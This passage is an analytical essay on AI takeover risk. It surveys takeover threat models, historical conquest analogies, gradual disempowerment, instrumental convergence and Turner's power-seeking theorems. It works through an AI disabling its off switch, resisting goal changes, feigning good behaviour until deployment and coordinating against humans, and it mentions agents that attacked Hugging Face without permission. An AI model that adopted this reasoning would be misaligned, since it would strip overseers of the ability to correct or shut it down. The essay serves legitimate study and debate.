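An AI with one of these abilities could use it to get others. If it were good at earning money, for instance, it could pay people to hack for it. But although an AI would need these abilities to gain power over humans, it's an open question how much intelligence alone could supply them. Even a brilliant talker can't persuade everyone, and an AI that designed a weapon would still have to get it built.

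### An opponent without a body

Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes essay that AIs could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. He was replying to the many people who find software hard to fear because it can't hold a gun. Human leaders also act through others, and a general may win a war without firing a shot. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine another planet with about as many people as ours, all highly skilled and able to reach us only through the internet. If they set out to bring down our civilisation, their lack of bodies on Earth would not be very reassuring.

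He expects there to be so many AIs that he doesn't think they would need Bostrom's superpowers. He accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs. But he expects businesses to have put AIs to work throughout the economy by then, perhaps in charge of robots and weapons, and he thinks a population that large would probably find a way to keep part of itself running.

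He also expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough. In revolutions, people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

Karnofsky's argument assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and can coordinate, and he leaves their motives for later essays. If both assumptions hold, he has a good answer to the objection that AIs lack bodies. But the argument depends heavily on coordination, because a million copies that can't find or trust one another couldn't act together.

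### Gorillas and tigers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the fear of making something more intelligent than ourselves "the gorilla problem". The gorilla and human lineages split about ten million years ago. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet people now decide whether gorillas keep their forests. Much of the damage comes from loggers, miners and farmers who are not hostile to gorillas.

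In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) predicts that living with AI will be like sleeping next to a tiger. People mostly keep pets that are weaker than they are. Smith's pet rabbit bit his finger by accident, and he notes that a tiger doing the same would have killed him. An obvious objection is that people put tigers in zoos, so being stronger in one way isn't enough to have power over humans. Smith could reply that people can do this because they are more intelligent than tigers.

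Humans needed more than intelligence to gain power over gorillas. People have had brains of about the modern size for some 300,000 years, but for nearly all that time they did not threaten gorillas as a species. Guns, roads, farming and a much larger population made the difference. Large brains were evidently necessary, since gorillas developed none of these things in the same period. An AI might not need to wait so long, because it can learn from what human civilisation has already written down.

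Gorillas also never had the chances to control humans that people have to control AI. They didn't design humans, choose what humans learned, or have a way to turn them off. Humans never relied on gorillas for food or electricity.

### How Cortés took Mexico

Conquests are a closer comparison, because both sides are human and can plan, bargain and lie. In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo described three cases in which a few hundred or a thousand Europeans beat far larger powers. He was responding to the assumption that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called this picture of military takeover simplistic.

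His first case is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island in a lake. On the way there, Cortés fought some local peoples and made allies of others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and tried to rule through him. Then the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's own to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the force and recruited the survivors.

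While Cortés was away, the city's people turned against the men he had left behind. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. Cortés returned the following May with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, and the city fell that August.

Weapons kept the small Spanish force alive when it was badly outnumbered. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, written before he had read much of the history, Kokotajlo guessed that steel armour mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. He gave that exact order a 20 per cent chance of being right. But the Spanish had the same weapons in 1520, when they failed to hold Tenochtitlan.

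Smallpox probably contributed more to Cortés's victory than the fairly small part Kokotajlo gives it. It arrived in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, too late to affect the capture of Moctezuma, and it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. But it also killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, months before the siege of Tenochtitlan began. Over the next century, epidemics killed most of the people who might have thrown off Spanish rule, which explains much of why the conquest lasted.

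Local allies made up about 99% of the soldiers in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades and had its own reasons to join. The Spaniards could not have besieged a city of that size alone.

That leaves what Kokotajlo calls strategic and diplomatic cunning. Cortés saw the value of holding the emperor, turned an army sent to arrest him into reinforcements, and found out who hated the Aztecs. Kokotajlo attributes this skill to experience, since Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, while the Aztecs had never dealt with anyone like the Spaniards. Nothing suggests that the Spaniards were more intelligent. Kokotajlo supposes that intelligence might give an AI the cunning that experience gave Cortés, and the analogy depends on that guess.

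He argues that cunning was important because he doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He may be right, but 500 equally cunning Spaniards without steel or horses would probably have died in their first battles. Each advantage was much more useful in combination with the others.

Cortés may also get too much credit. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that the conquerors wrote their letters and memoirs partly to justify what they had done. Cortés had another reason to impress the king because his expedition was illegal.

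Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures alongside their successes, but some of the failures were terrible. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the coast, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four of the men came back. Narváez found no rich empire with a ruler to kidnap and subjects ready to rebel. If this pattern holds for AI, a centralised state might be easier for it to capture than a looser society.

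In another of Kokotajlo's cases, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did. No epidemic helped him, which suggests that a small force can win without one. But he left the great inland empires alone, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

### When intelligence means getting one's way

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay posted to an online forum, reaches the same conclusion without appealing to history. It traces the word "intelligence" to the Latin for "choose between" and defines it as whatever lets an agent choose what happens, even against active opposition. By this definition, an AI more intelligent than all humans gets its way, and the essay says outright that "there are no extra argument steps necessary".

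The conclusion that a more intelligent AI would dominate humans follows only because the essay defines intelligence by the ability to win. If someone defines the stronger of two boxers as the one who would win, the stronger boxer always wins, but nobody can identify him by looking at his muscles. Similarly, proofs, exam results and chip counts can't show that an AI has more of this kind of intelligence than humanity. Showing that would require separate evidence that the AI could win.

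The essay's better argument is that small advantages add up. Its example is Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, where by its rough estimate each extra 1,500 rating points triples a player's odds of winning an otherwise even match. An average player has about 2,000 points and the best about 14,000, a gap of eight such steps, so the best player's odds are 3^8 to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

A slight advantage can be enough to prevail over many contests. An AI with a 55 per cent chance of winning each contest would have about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 contests, and a more than 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001. This assumes that the contests are independent and equally important, and that the AI survives its losses. If people would switch it off after one defeat, it would probably be switched off within the first two contests.

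Both sides in a game also usually start with equal material. The best chess programs beat every grandmaster on even terms, but a grandmaster would normally win a slow game against a program that started without its queen. An AI with no army, land or legal rights would also start at a disadvantage, and nobody knows how much skill it would need to overcome it.

The slight advantage might soon become large. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that Go programs went from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best within about a year. A critic of the essay objected that its overall case relies on AI improving very fast, which is disputed. The Go comparison is also limited because an AI can't practise taking over the world the way Go programs could practise endlessly against themselves.

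### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change the world around it. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they use this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. Like Chollet, they think people owe their power mostly to tools and institutions, and they see AI as another such tool. They think it adds to human power as long as people decide what it can access, and they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling it.

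They also expect AI to affect society slowly. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, there is a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society, because both benefits and harms come when people deploy it. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives the example of AI passing the bar exam, although lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. According to a Carnegie Endowment podcast summary, Kapoor argues that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices before they can wield real power.

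*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't prove that AI will behave like electricity or the internet. A more basic problem is that people can lose control of what an AI can access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, did so without permission. If a system can get past barriers on its own, greater capability brings some power, though how much depends on how good the barriers are.

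Some of those barriers are physical. An AI needs constant electricity, and it needs new chips as the old ones fail. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would lose half its hardware in under seven years. Most of the best chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on lithography machines that only one Dutch company makes. Until robots can mine, build and repair, an AI that got rid of people would eventually stop running.

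An AI could depend on people without being under their control. Slave owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved and still dominated them. An AI that needed engineers would have a reason to keep them alive and working, whether by force, payment or trade. Its dependence would therefore protect people better from extermination than from domination.

Prediction has limits as well. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. In some systems, small errors grow so fast that more intelligence helps little. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, starting with measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about twenty days. A plan for world domination would have to work despite years of such surprises. But Cortés conquered Mexico without being able to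 foresee much. He knew almost nothing about the country when he landed, and he changed his plans as he learned.

Defenders will also have AI. A bank can use a model to find and fix holes in its software before an attacker exploits them. That helps if the defending AI is about as capable as the attacking one, if its owners act on what it finds, and if it is on their side. Karnofsky worries about the last condition. In his scenario, the AIs that people turn to for help are part of the revolt.

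### Who would be on which side

Comparing all AIs with all humans treats each group as one team. Karnofsky relies on this assumption when he dismisses the idea that rival companies and governments with their own AIs would keep one another in check. He says that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans, provided that the AIs' goals differ from ours and they are willing to coordinate. If AIs built by rival companies have different goals, the total is a poor guide to who would prevail. Similarly, an observer of the Spanish conquest of Mexico who counted Europeans against natives would have misjudged who was on each side and how likely each was to win.

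Suppose three groups of AIs and two blocs of people each hold a fifth of the world's strength, and any three can overpower the other two. Of the ten possible winning coalitions of three, only one would set all the AIs against all the people. The other nine include both AIs and people. The ten aren't equally likely, since AIs with similar goals, or copies of the same model, might find it easier to trust one another.

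Kokotajlo finds it more natural to imagine people fighting people, with AI advisers on one side. In his scenario, the side with the advisers wins, but by the end of the war the advisers are its real rulers. He notes that the conquistadors fought among themselves throughout and still won, so divisions among AIs might not protect humans. The stronger members of a mixed coalition can also turn on the weaker ones, as the Spaniards did after Tenochtitlan fell, when they broke their treaties with the allies who had done most of the fighting.

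On the other hand, an AI that plans a revolt can't be sure that other AIs won't report it. Their owners would reward them for reporting it, and an AI whose own goals depended on the present order would lose by joining the revolt. Divisions within either group, people or AIs, make it easier for the other to find allies.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People could also lose control without an AI revolt. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI can do the work more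 cheaply, companies and states will no longer need people in these ways, and people will lose much of their influence.

The process starts with ordinary competition. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. Young people see which jobs are likely to disappear and stop training for them, which leaves employers even more reliant on AI. Wages might rise while people are still essential for the tasks AI can't do, and then collapse.

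Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while labour's share of it falls from 60 per cent to 6. Workers' total income doubles, so life may feel better than ever, but their smaller share would be relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford what they need to live.

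States that live on oil revenue may be a precedent for how AI could weaken people's political power. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Even a dictator needs some people's cooperation, because soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that check.

In culture, AI companions and AI-made entertainment could take over much of what people now provide for one another. Ideas that ruin the people who believe them have tended to die out with those people, but would no longer have to if AIs can keep them going. Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever to make and share their art but little influence over the countries they live in.

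Fixing one of these problems may worsen another. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

Humans could lose control in this way even if no AI wanted power and each one did exactly what its user asked. The result might not be domination, since there may be no single party in charge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the effort to manage it would have to focus on how society absorbs AI.

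People might still own the AIs. If everyone held shares in them, labour's falling share of income would matter much less. If a few people held nearly all the shares, most of humanity would lose influence to those few rather than to machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI may concentrate power among its owners, but think that owners too may hand over their decisions, because AIs will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. Narayanan's view may be similar. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he expects AI to take over most of the decisions of an executive like Apple's Tim Cook. If so, humans could lose control even if AI remains a normal technology.

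The theory's weakest point is its account of resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, and he thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause upheaval before it arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't, and that the companies that gain will use their money to shape laws and opinion.

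Both sides could be right at different times. Workers who strike while their employers still need them have leverage, but the same strike ten years later might achieve nothing. Jedlička's argument is stronger for the early years, when people could still use that leverage to write rules that outlast it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much leverage remains by tracking labour's share of the economy, AI's share as a separate category, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes.

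## Why an AI might seek power

People could lose their influence gradually even if no AI wanted power, but a deliberate takeover requires an AI with some reason to attempt one.

### Whether an AI needs a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution linked the two in humans. Our ancestors competed for rank, and intelligence helped them win it and have children. Orangutans are clever too, but they live largely alone and the females don't seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct or an urge to rule.

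LeCun has since repeated the point on social media. According to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he expects people to stay in charge even after AI surpasses them in every domain. Leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and he thinks AI will be like those staff. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he wrote that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

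The novelist Karl von Wendt replied that LeCun was assuming there would be no conflict between people and their AIs. If an AI's goals differ from ours, people may get in its way, giving it a reason to overpower them whether or not it likes power. He added that dictators often start out working for someone else. A comment in *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a forum discussion of LeCun's post, extends the argument to animals, which often dominate others to get food or mates.

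Stuart Russell put a similar argument to LeCun in an exchange quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but it has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot would press the button however small the risk of being switched off, even without hatred or a survival instinct. If the coffee is worth 1 and the risk is 1 per cent, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button.

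A penalty of more than 0.01 for pressing the button would reverse the robot's choice. Russell's example therefore shows that an AI can have a motive for violence without any drive to dominate, but only if its goal leaves out nearly everything else that people care about. LeCun is probably right that AI won't inherit an ape's ambition. He makes a separate claim that designers can simply build in submission, but von Wendt objects that nobody knows how.

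### Basic drives and convergent goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first detailed version of von Wendt's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would try to improve and protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. He called these "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

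Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot that wants only to play chess. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it could then play no chess. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from his website, adds that the robot would resist a programmer who tried to make it play draughts as well as chess, since it would then play less chess.

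Omohundro's argument relies on AIs becoming more consistent as they improve themselves. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money without ending up anywhere better. An AI that noticed such a flaw in itself would have a reason to fix it. Omohundro expects such an AI to eventually have a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number, and to choose whatever action has the highest expected number.

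Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepted most of this but was more cautious. He pointed out that beliefs which break the rules of probability cost an AI little if nobody is around to exploit them with clever bets, so it might not bother to correct them all. He also disliked the word "drive", because people file tax returns to avoid trouble and nobody thinks they have a drive to do it. His own term, instrumental convergence, covers five things that help with a wide range of final goals:

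- Survival, because an AI that still exists can keep working towards its goal. A copy with the same goal would do just as well, so it need not care about any particular body.
- Unchanged final goals, because a future self with other goals would work towards something else.
- Greater intelligence, because it leads to better decisions. It may not be worth the cost to an AI that can get reliable advice. A young sea squirt swims about until it finds a rock to settle on, and then digests part of its own brain.
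- Better technology, because it gets more out of the same materials.
- More resources, because almost any project can use them.

Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could want nothing except to calculate the digits of pi. He drew support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. If Hume was right, an AI could know everything about morality and still not care about it. Bostrom thought the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because he used "intelligence" to mean only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.

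LeCun and Zador agree with Bostrom that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal. They concluded that people can give AI harmless goals, while Bostrom concluded that nobody can count on AI to develop good ones by itself. Both conclusions follow from this, and which matters more depends on how well developers can control the goals an AI ends up with.

The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and certain goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. Language models learn from human writing, so their goals are unlikely to be a random draw from all possible goals. A model is therefore unlikely to be obsessed with digits of pi, but it could learn ambition as well as kindness, since human writing contains plenty of both.

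### An ordinary goal worked through

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of its office coffee. The staff want 80 cups a day, or 20,000 over a year of 250 working days. The AI's only final goal is for the staff to get as many of those cups as possible. Assume it plans ahead and knows the manager can switch it off.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the manager will switch the AI off halfway through the year, and that the staff would then make only half as much coffee themselves. A shutdown would mean 5,000 fewer cups, so a 5 per cent risk of one means 250 fewer on average. The AI can expect the staff to get 19,750 cups if it does nothing and 20,000 if it disables the switch. It therefore has a reason to protect itself even though it places no value on its own existence. That reason would disappear if an equally good machine were ready to take over, because a shutdown would then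 not reduce the amount of coffee.

It also assumes that the attempt requires few resources and is likely to work. Suppose the manager switches the AI off at the start of the year if the attempt fails, which leaves the staff with 10,000 cups. Disabling the switch is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 2.5 per cent.

Resources help because money could buy a spare coffee machine for use during breakdowns. This assumes that each added resource provides enough extra coffee to justify the effort of getting it. One spare might easily do so, but a second would add much less, and a coffee plantation would add almost nothing that the office could drink.

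Now suppose the manager plans to make the AI supply tea instead. The staff would get less coffee, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change if it judges the future by its present goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the idea that rationality requires it to judge this way. The paper argues that an AI that gives up its goal isn't neglecting the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but an AI that chooses plans by how much coffee they lead to will still reject the tea plan.

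Omohundro and Bostrom list further exceptions. An AI might change its goals to make a promise believable, or to save the resources needed to store a part it will never use. The page on Omohundro's website suggests that a very poor AI might accept payment to promote a marketer's products.

The derivation also assumes that the AI values only coffee. If it valued the manager's authority at more than 250 cups, it would leave the switch alone.

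### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tried to lay out the steps between an AI that guards its coffee machine and one that disempowers humanity, and to give each step a probability. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what power over people would allow them to do. He asked whether such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's long-term future.

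| Carlsmith's premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
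| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. The first two premises look easier to accept now than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100 per cent and leaving the others unchanged would raise the original estimate to 9.9 per cent.

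Carlsmith did not think the figures were precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Splitting a forecast into many premises can also lower the total, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. A version with three premises also gave about 5 per cent, but he had tried to keep his answers consistent, so this is a weak check.

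Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence mainly in the third and fourth premises. He applies it only to misaligned AIs that plan strategically, and he doesn't regard every fault as an attempt to gain power. For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid might wrongly cut off one of two towns during storms. That could do serious harm, but the AI would be seeking power only if it did something like hack into more computers to run its calculations, or resist being removed from the grid.

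He gave the third premise only 40 per cent because training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and because developers will be watching for deception. For the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning before the damage reached a trillion dollars. But he doubted that all companies and countries would be careful, and thought the less responsible ones would pressure the others to take the same risks.

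### How training could produce the wrong goals

Developers train a language model by scoring what it does and adjusting its weights towards whatever scores well. They don't write a final goal into it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this training method will lead to catastrophe, but he gives several examples of it going wrong.

Sometimes the score itself is a poor measure of what the developers want, a problem known as reward mis-specification. In one case, an AI rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry ones. Russell's more alarming example is a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives tumours to every living person because that is the quickest way to test treatments.

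An AI can also learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards the right behaviour. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it happens because different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, and collecting keys was always useful. When they moved it to places with many keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another AI learned to chop down trees as fast as it could where trees were plentiful, then cleared the forest when moved somewhere new.

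More training in more varied settings would catch many such errors. It would catch fewer in an AI that understood what its developers wanted to see, because an AI with bad goals might behave well until it had a better opportunity to pursue them. Carlsmith thinks this could happen but regards it as fairly specific behaviour, since the AI would have to care about what happens after training, expect to gain from being deployed, and avoid detection.

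### From useful power to total power

Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misaligned AIs. His objection is that the argument for catastrophe runs together three claims about power:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue it.
3. A wide range of them are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

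Bostrom's definition links the first claim to the second with the word "implying". Thorstad thinks this inference needs an argument, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim is much stronger still. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it.

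The bank example shows that an agent may not seek power even when power would be useful to it. Thorstad's scruples keep him out of the bank, but the example doesn't show that AIs would share them. Proponents of the argument worry about AIs that lack such scruples, so much of their case depends on how badly wrong training could go.

Thorstad thinks an AI would have to be very badly misaligned to cause a catastrophe. An AI that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A catastrophic AI would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that a feasible amount of that thing would outweigh the loss. He says no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to this, and many involve very simple systems.

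Thorstad also thinks language models have made Russell's cancer example out of date. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible research strategies. Although his instruction had not ruled out harming people, the model refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, and explained that its aim would be to save lives, "not to create unnecessary harm".

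This is good evidence against one version of the fear, in which a machine takes a badly worded request literally because it doesn't understand what people mean. A developer no longer has to list every forbidden way to cure cancer. But a model can understand a value without acting on it. GPT-4o was also answering a question in conversation, where it gave up nothing by refusing. A misaligned model trying to gain people's trust would give the same answer.

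A better test would give a model a real task, tools and a harmful shortcut, and observe what it did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could almost certainly have explained why breaking into another company's systems was wrong. Their behaviour fell far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, but it shows that moral knowledge doesn't guarantee restraint. Thorstad also argues, however, that models with this understanding are less likely to exploit badly stated goals. If a model understands what its developers meant, they can at least try to train it to act accordingly.

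The third claim is also stronger than Carlsmith needs. Thorstad asks for evidence that a wide range of agents would probably seek catastrophic power, but Carlsmith needs only some systems in use to do so. Even after they have done a trillion dollars of damage, he puts the chance of full disempowerment at less than 50 per cent. If one AI in a thousand had such aims, the third claim would be false, but there could still be a serious risk. However, the fewer such AIs there are, the more people and other AIs would oppose them. Thorstad has a strong case that the informal argument does not show that catastrophe is likely, and a weaker one against a risk of 5 or 10 per cent. Sceptics' doubts about such informal arguments have led other researchers to look for mathematical proofs that most goals would give an agent reason to seek power.

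### Goals with limits and deadlines

How far an AI would go to gain power depends heavily on whether its goal has a maximum. The coffee AI can't do better than 20,000 cups and already expects 19,750. More power could gain it at most 250 cups, while a failure at the start of the year would lose it nearly 10,000. It should therefore refuse any scheme with more than a 2.5 per cent chance of failing in that way, including world domination.

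Without the ceiling and the one-year deadline, the AI would want to make as much coffee as possible, for anyone, at any time. If controlling the world's farms would yield an extra billion cups, a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining that control is worth 100,000 cups, or five years' supply for the office. The AI would therefore risk its job for a tiny chance of enormous power. Many of the most frightening examples, such as an AI that calculates digits of pi or one that makes paperclips, involve goals like this, where more is always better.

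Bostrom warns that a ceiling may not be enough on its own. Suppose an AI has to make 32 paperclips and is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. A further check could make it 99.9 per cent sure, and another 99.99 per cent. If checking has no downside for the AI, it always has a reason to check again, and it could use unlimited resources doing so. But even a small penalty would stop it. If it counted each check as being as bad as losing a tenth of a percentage point of certainty, it would stop after the first. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a more direct limit, which is to give an AI the goal of using as few resources as possible.

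An AI with a short deadline has less reason to seek power, because power usually takes time to acquire. If it cares only about finishing a report by Friday, it gains nothing from a plan that would put it in control next year, or from spending months winning people's trust before turning on them. Carlsmith lists short time horizons among the reasons the damage might stay below a trillion dollars.

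An AI told to finish a report by Friday could still do harm before then, for instance by taking over other people's computers to get it done. Some of the most valuable jobs, such as running a company or a research programme, have no natural end, and competition might favour AIs that pursue open-ended goals. The time limit also has to be part of the AI's actual goal. An instruction to stop on Friday is little protection if training has given the model a lasting desire to get as much work done as possible.

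## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, tried to state the dispute over whether AI would seek power precisely enough for proof. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), he, Smith and colleagues proved that in many simple environments, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is best for most goals.

### States, actions and rewards

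The proofs concern Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes one decision after another. At each step, the world is in one of a set of states. The agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward each time it visits the state. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is a snapshot of the whole maze, and the actions are the directions in which the player can move.

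A discount rate, written γ and set between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step from now and about 3.5 if it comes in ten. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards, and V*(s) is that total when the agent starts in state s.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

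power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The average is over whatever distribution of reward functions the researcher chooses. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The definition fits the everyday ideas that money is power, since money helps with many different goals, and that someone tied to a chair has very little power.

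### One end state against three

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one end state forever, or go to a junction that leads to three other end states. Each state has a random reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent can only keep collecting the same reward, so the power of that state is the average reward, 0.5. At the junction the agent can pick the best of three end states, so the junction's power is the average of the highest of three draws, 0.75.

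If only the end state matters, shutdown is the best choice when its reward is the highest of the four, which happens in a quarter of draws. Discounting makes shutdown more attractive, because the junction delays the agent by a step. Shutdown is then best if its reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the junction's own reward plus γ times the best of the three other end rewards. The chance of that is 0.5 − 0.25γ, which is 27.5 per cent when γ is 0.9 and approaches 50 per cent as γ approaches 0 and the agent cares only about the next step.

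### The symmetry argument

Those figures depend on independent, equally likely rewards, but the theorem holds without that assumption. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one other end state turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours the junction. For example, the original function might assign 9 to shutdown and 6, 4 and 1 to the other end states. Different functions stay different after the same swap, so at least as many functions favour the junction as favour shutdown. These four numbers can be assigned in 24 ways, of which 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour the junction.

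Turner and colleagues proved that when the futures open after one action contain a copy of the futures open after another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. "Copy" here means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states would turn everything the agent could do after the second action into something it could do after the first.

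Few environments match so neatly, so Turner and colleagues proved another version for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. It requires a match only between the states or cycles in which the agent could end up. Most reward functions therefore give such an agent a reason not to settle in any one state when it could settle in several others. Since researchers usually model shutdown as a single state with no exit, most reward functions favour avoiding it. In one Pac-Man position, for example, moving left leads to death and a single "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions over these outcomes favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's real scoring.

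However, a more powerful position is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one route can reach three end states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. With random rewards as before, the first route offers more power, 0.75 compared with 0.67. But the agent should take it only if the third end state is the best, which happens a third of the time.

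### Keeping options open and controlling people

In these theorems, power means an agent's control over its own future, which it can keep without controlling anyone else. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Most reward functions favour not smashing the vase straight away, because smashing it would permanently remove some options. This reasoning predicts both resistance to shutdown and some care to avoid damaging other people's belongings.

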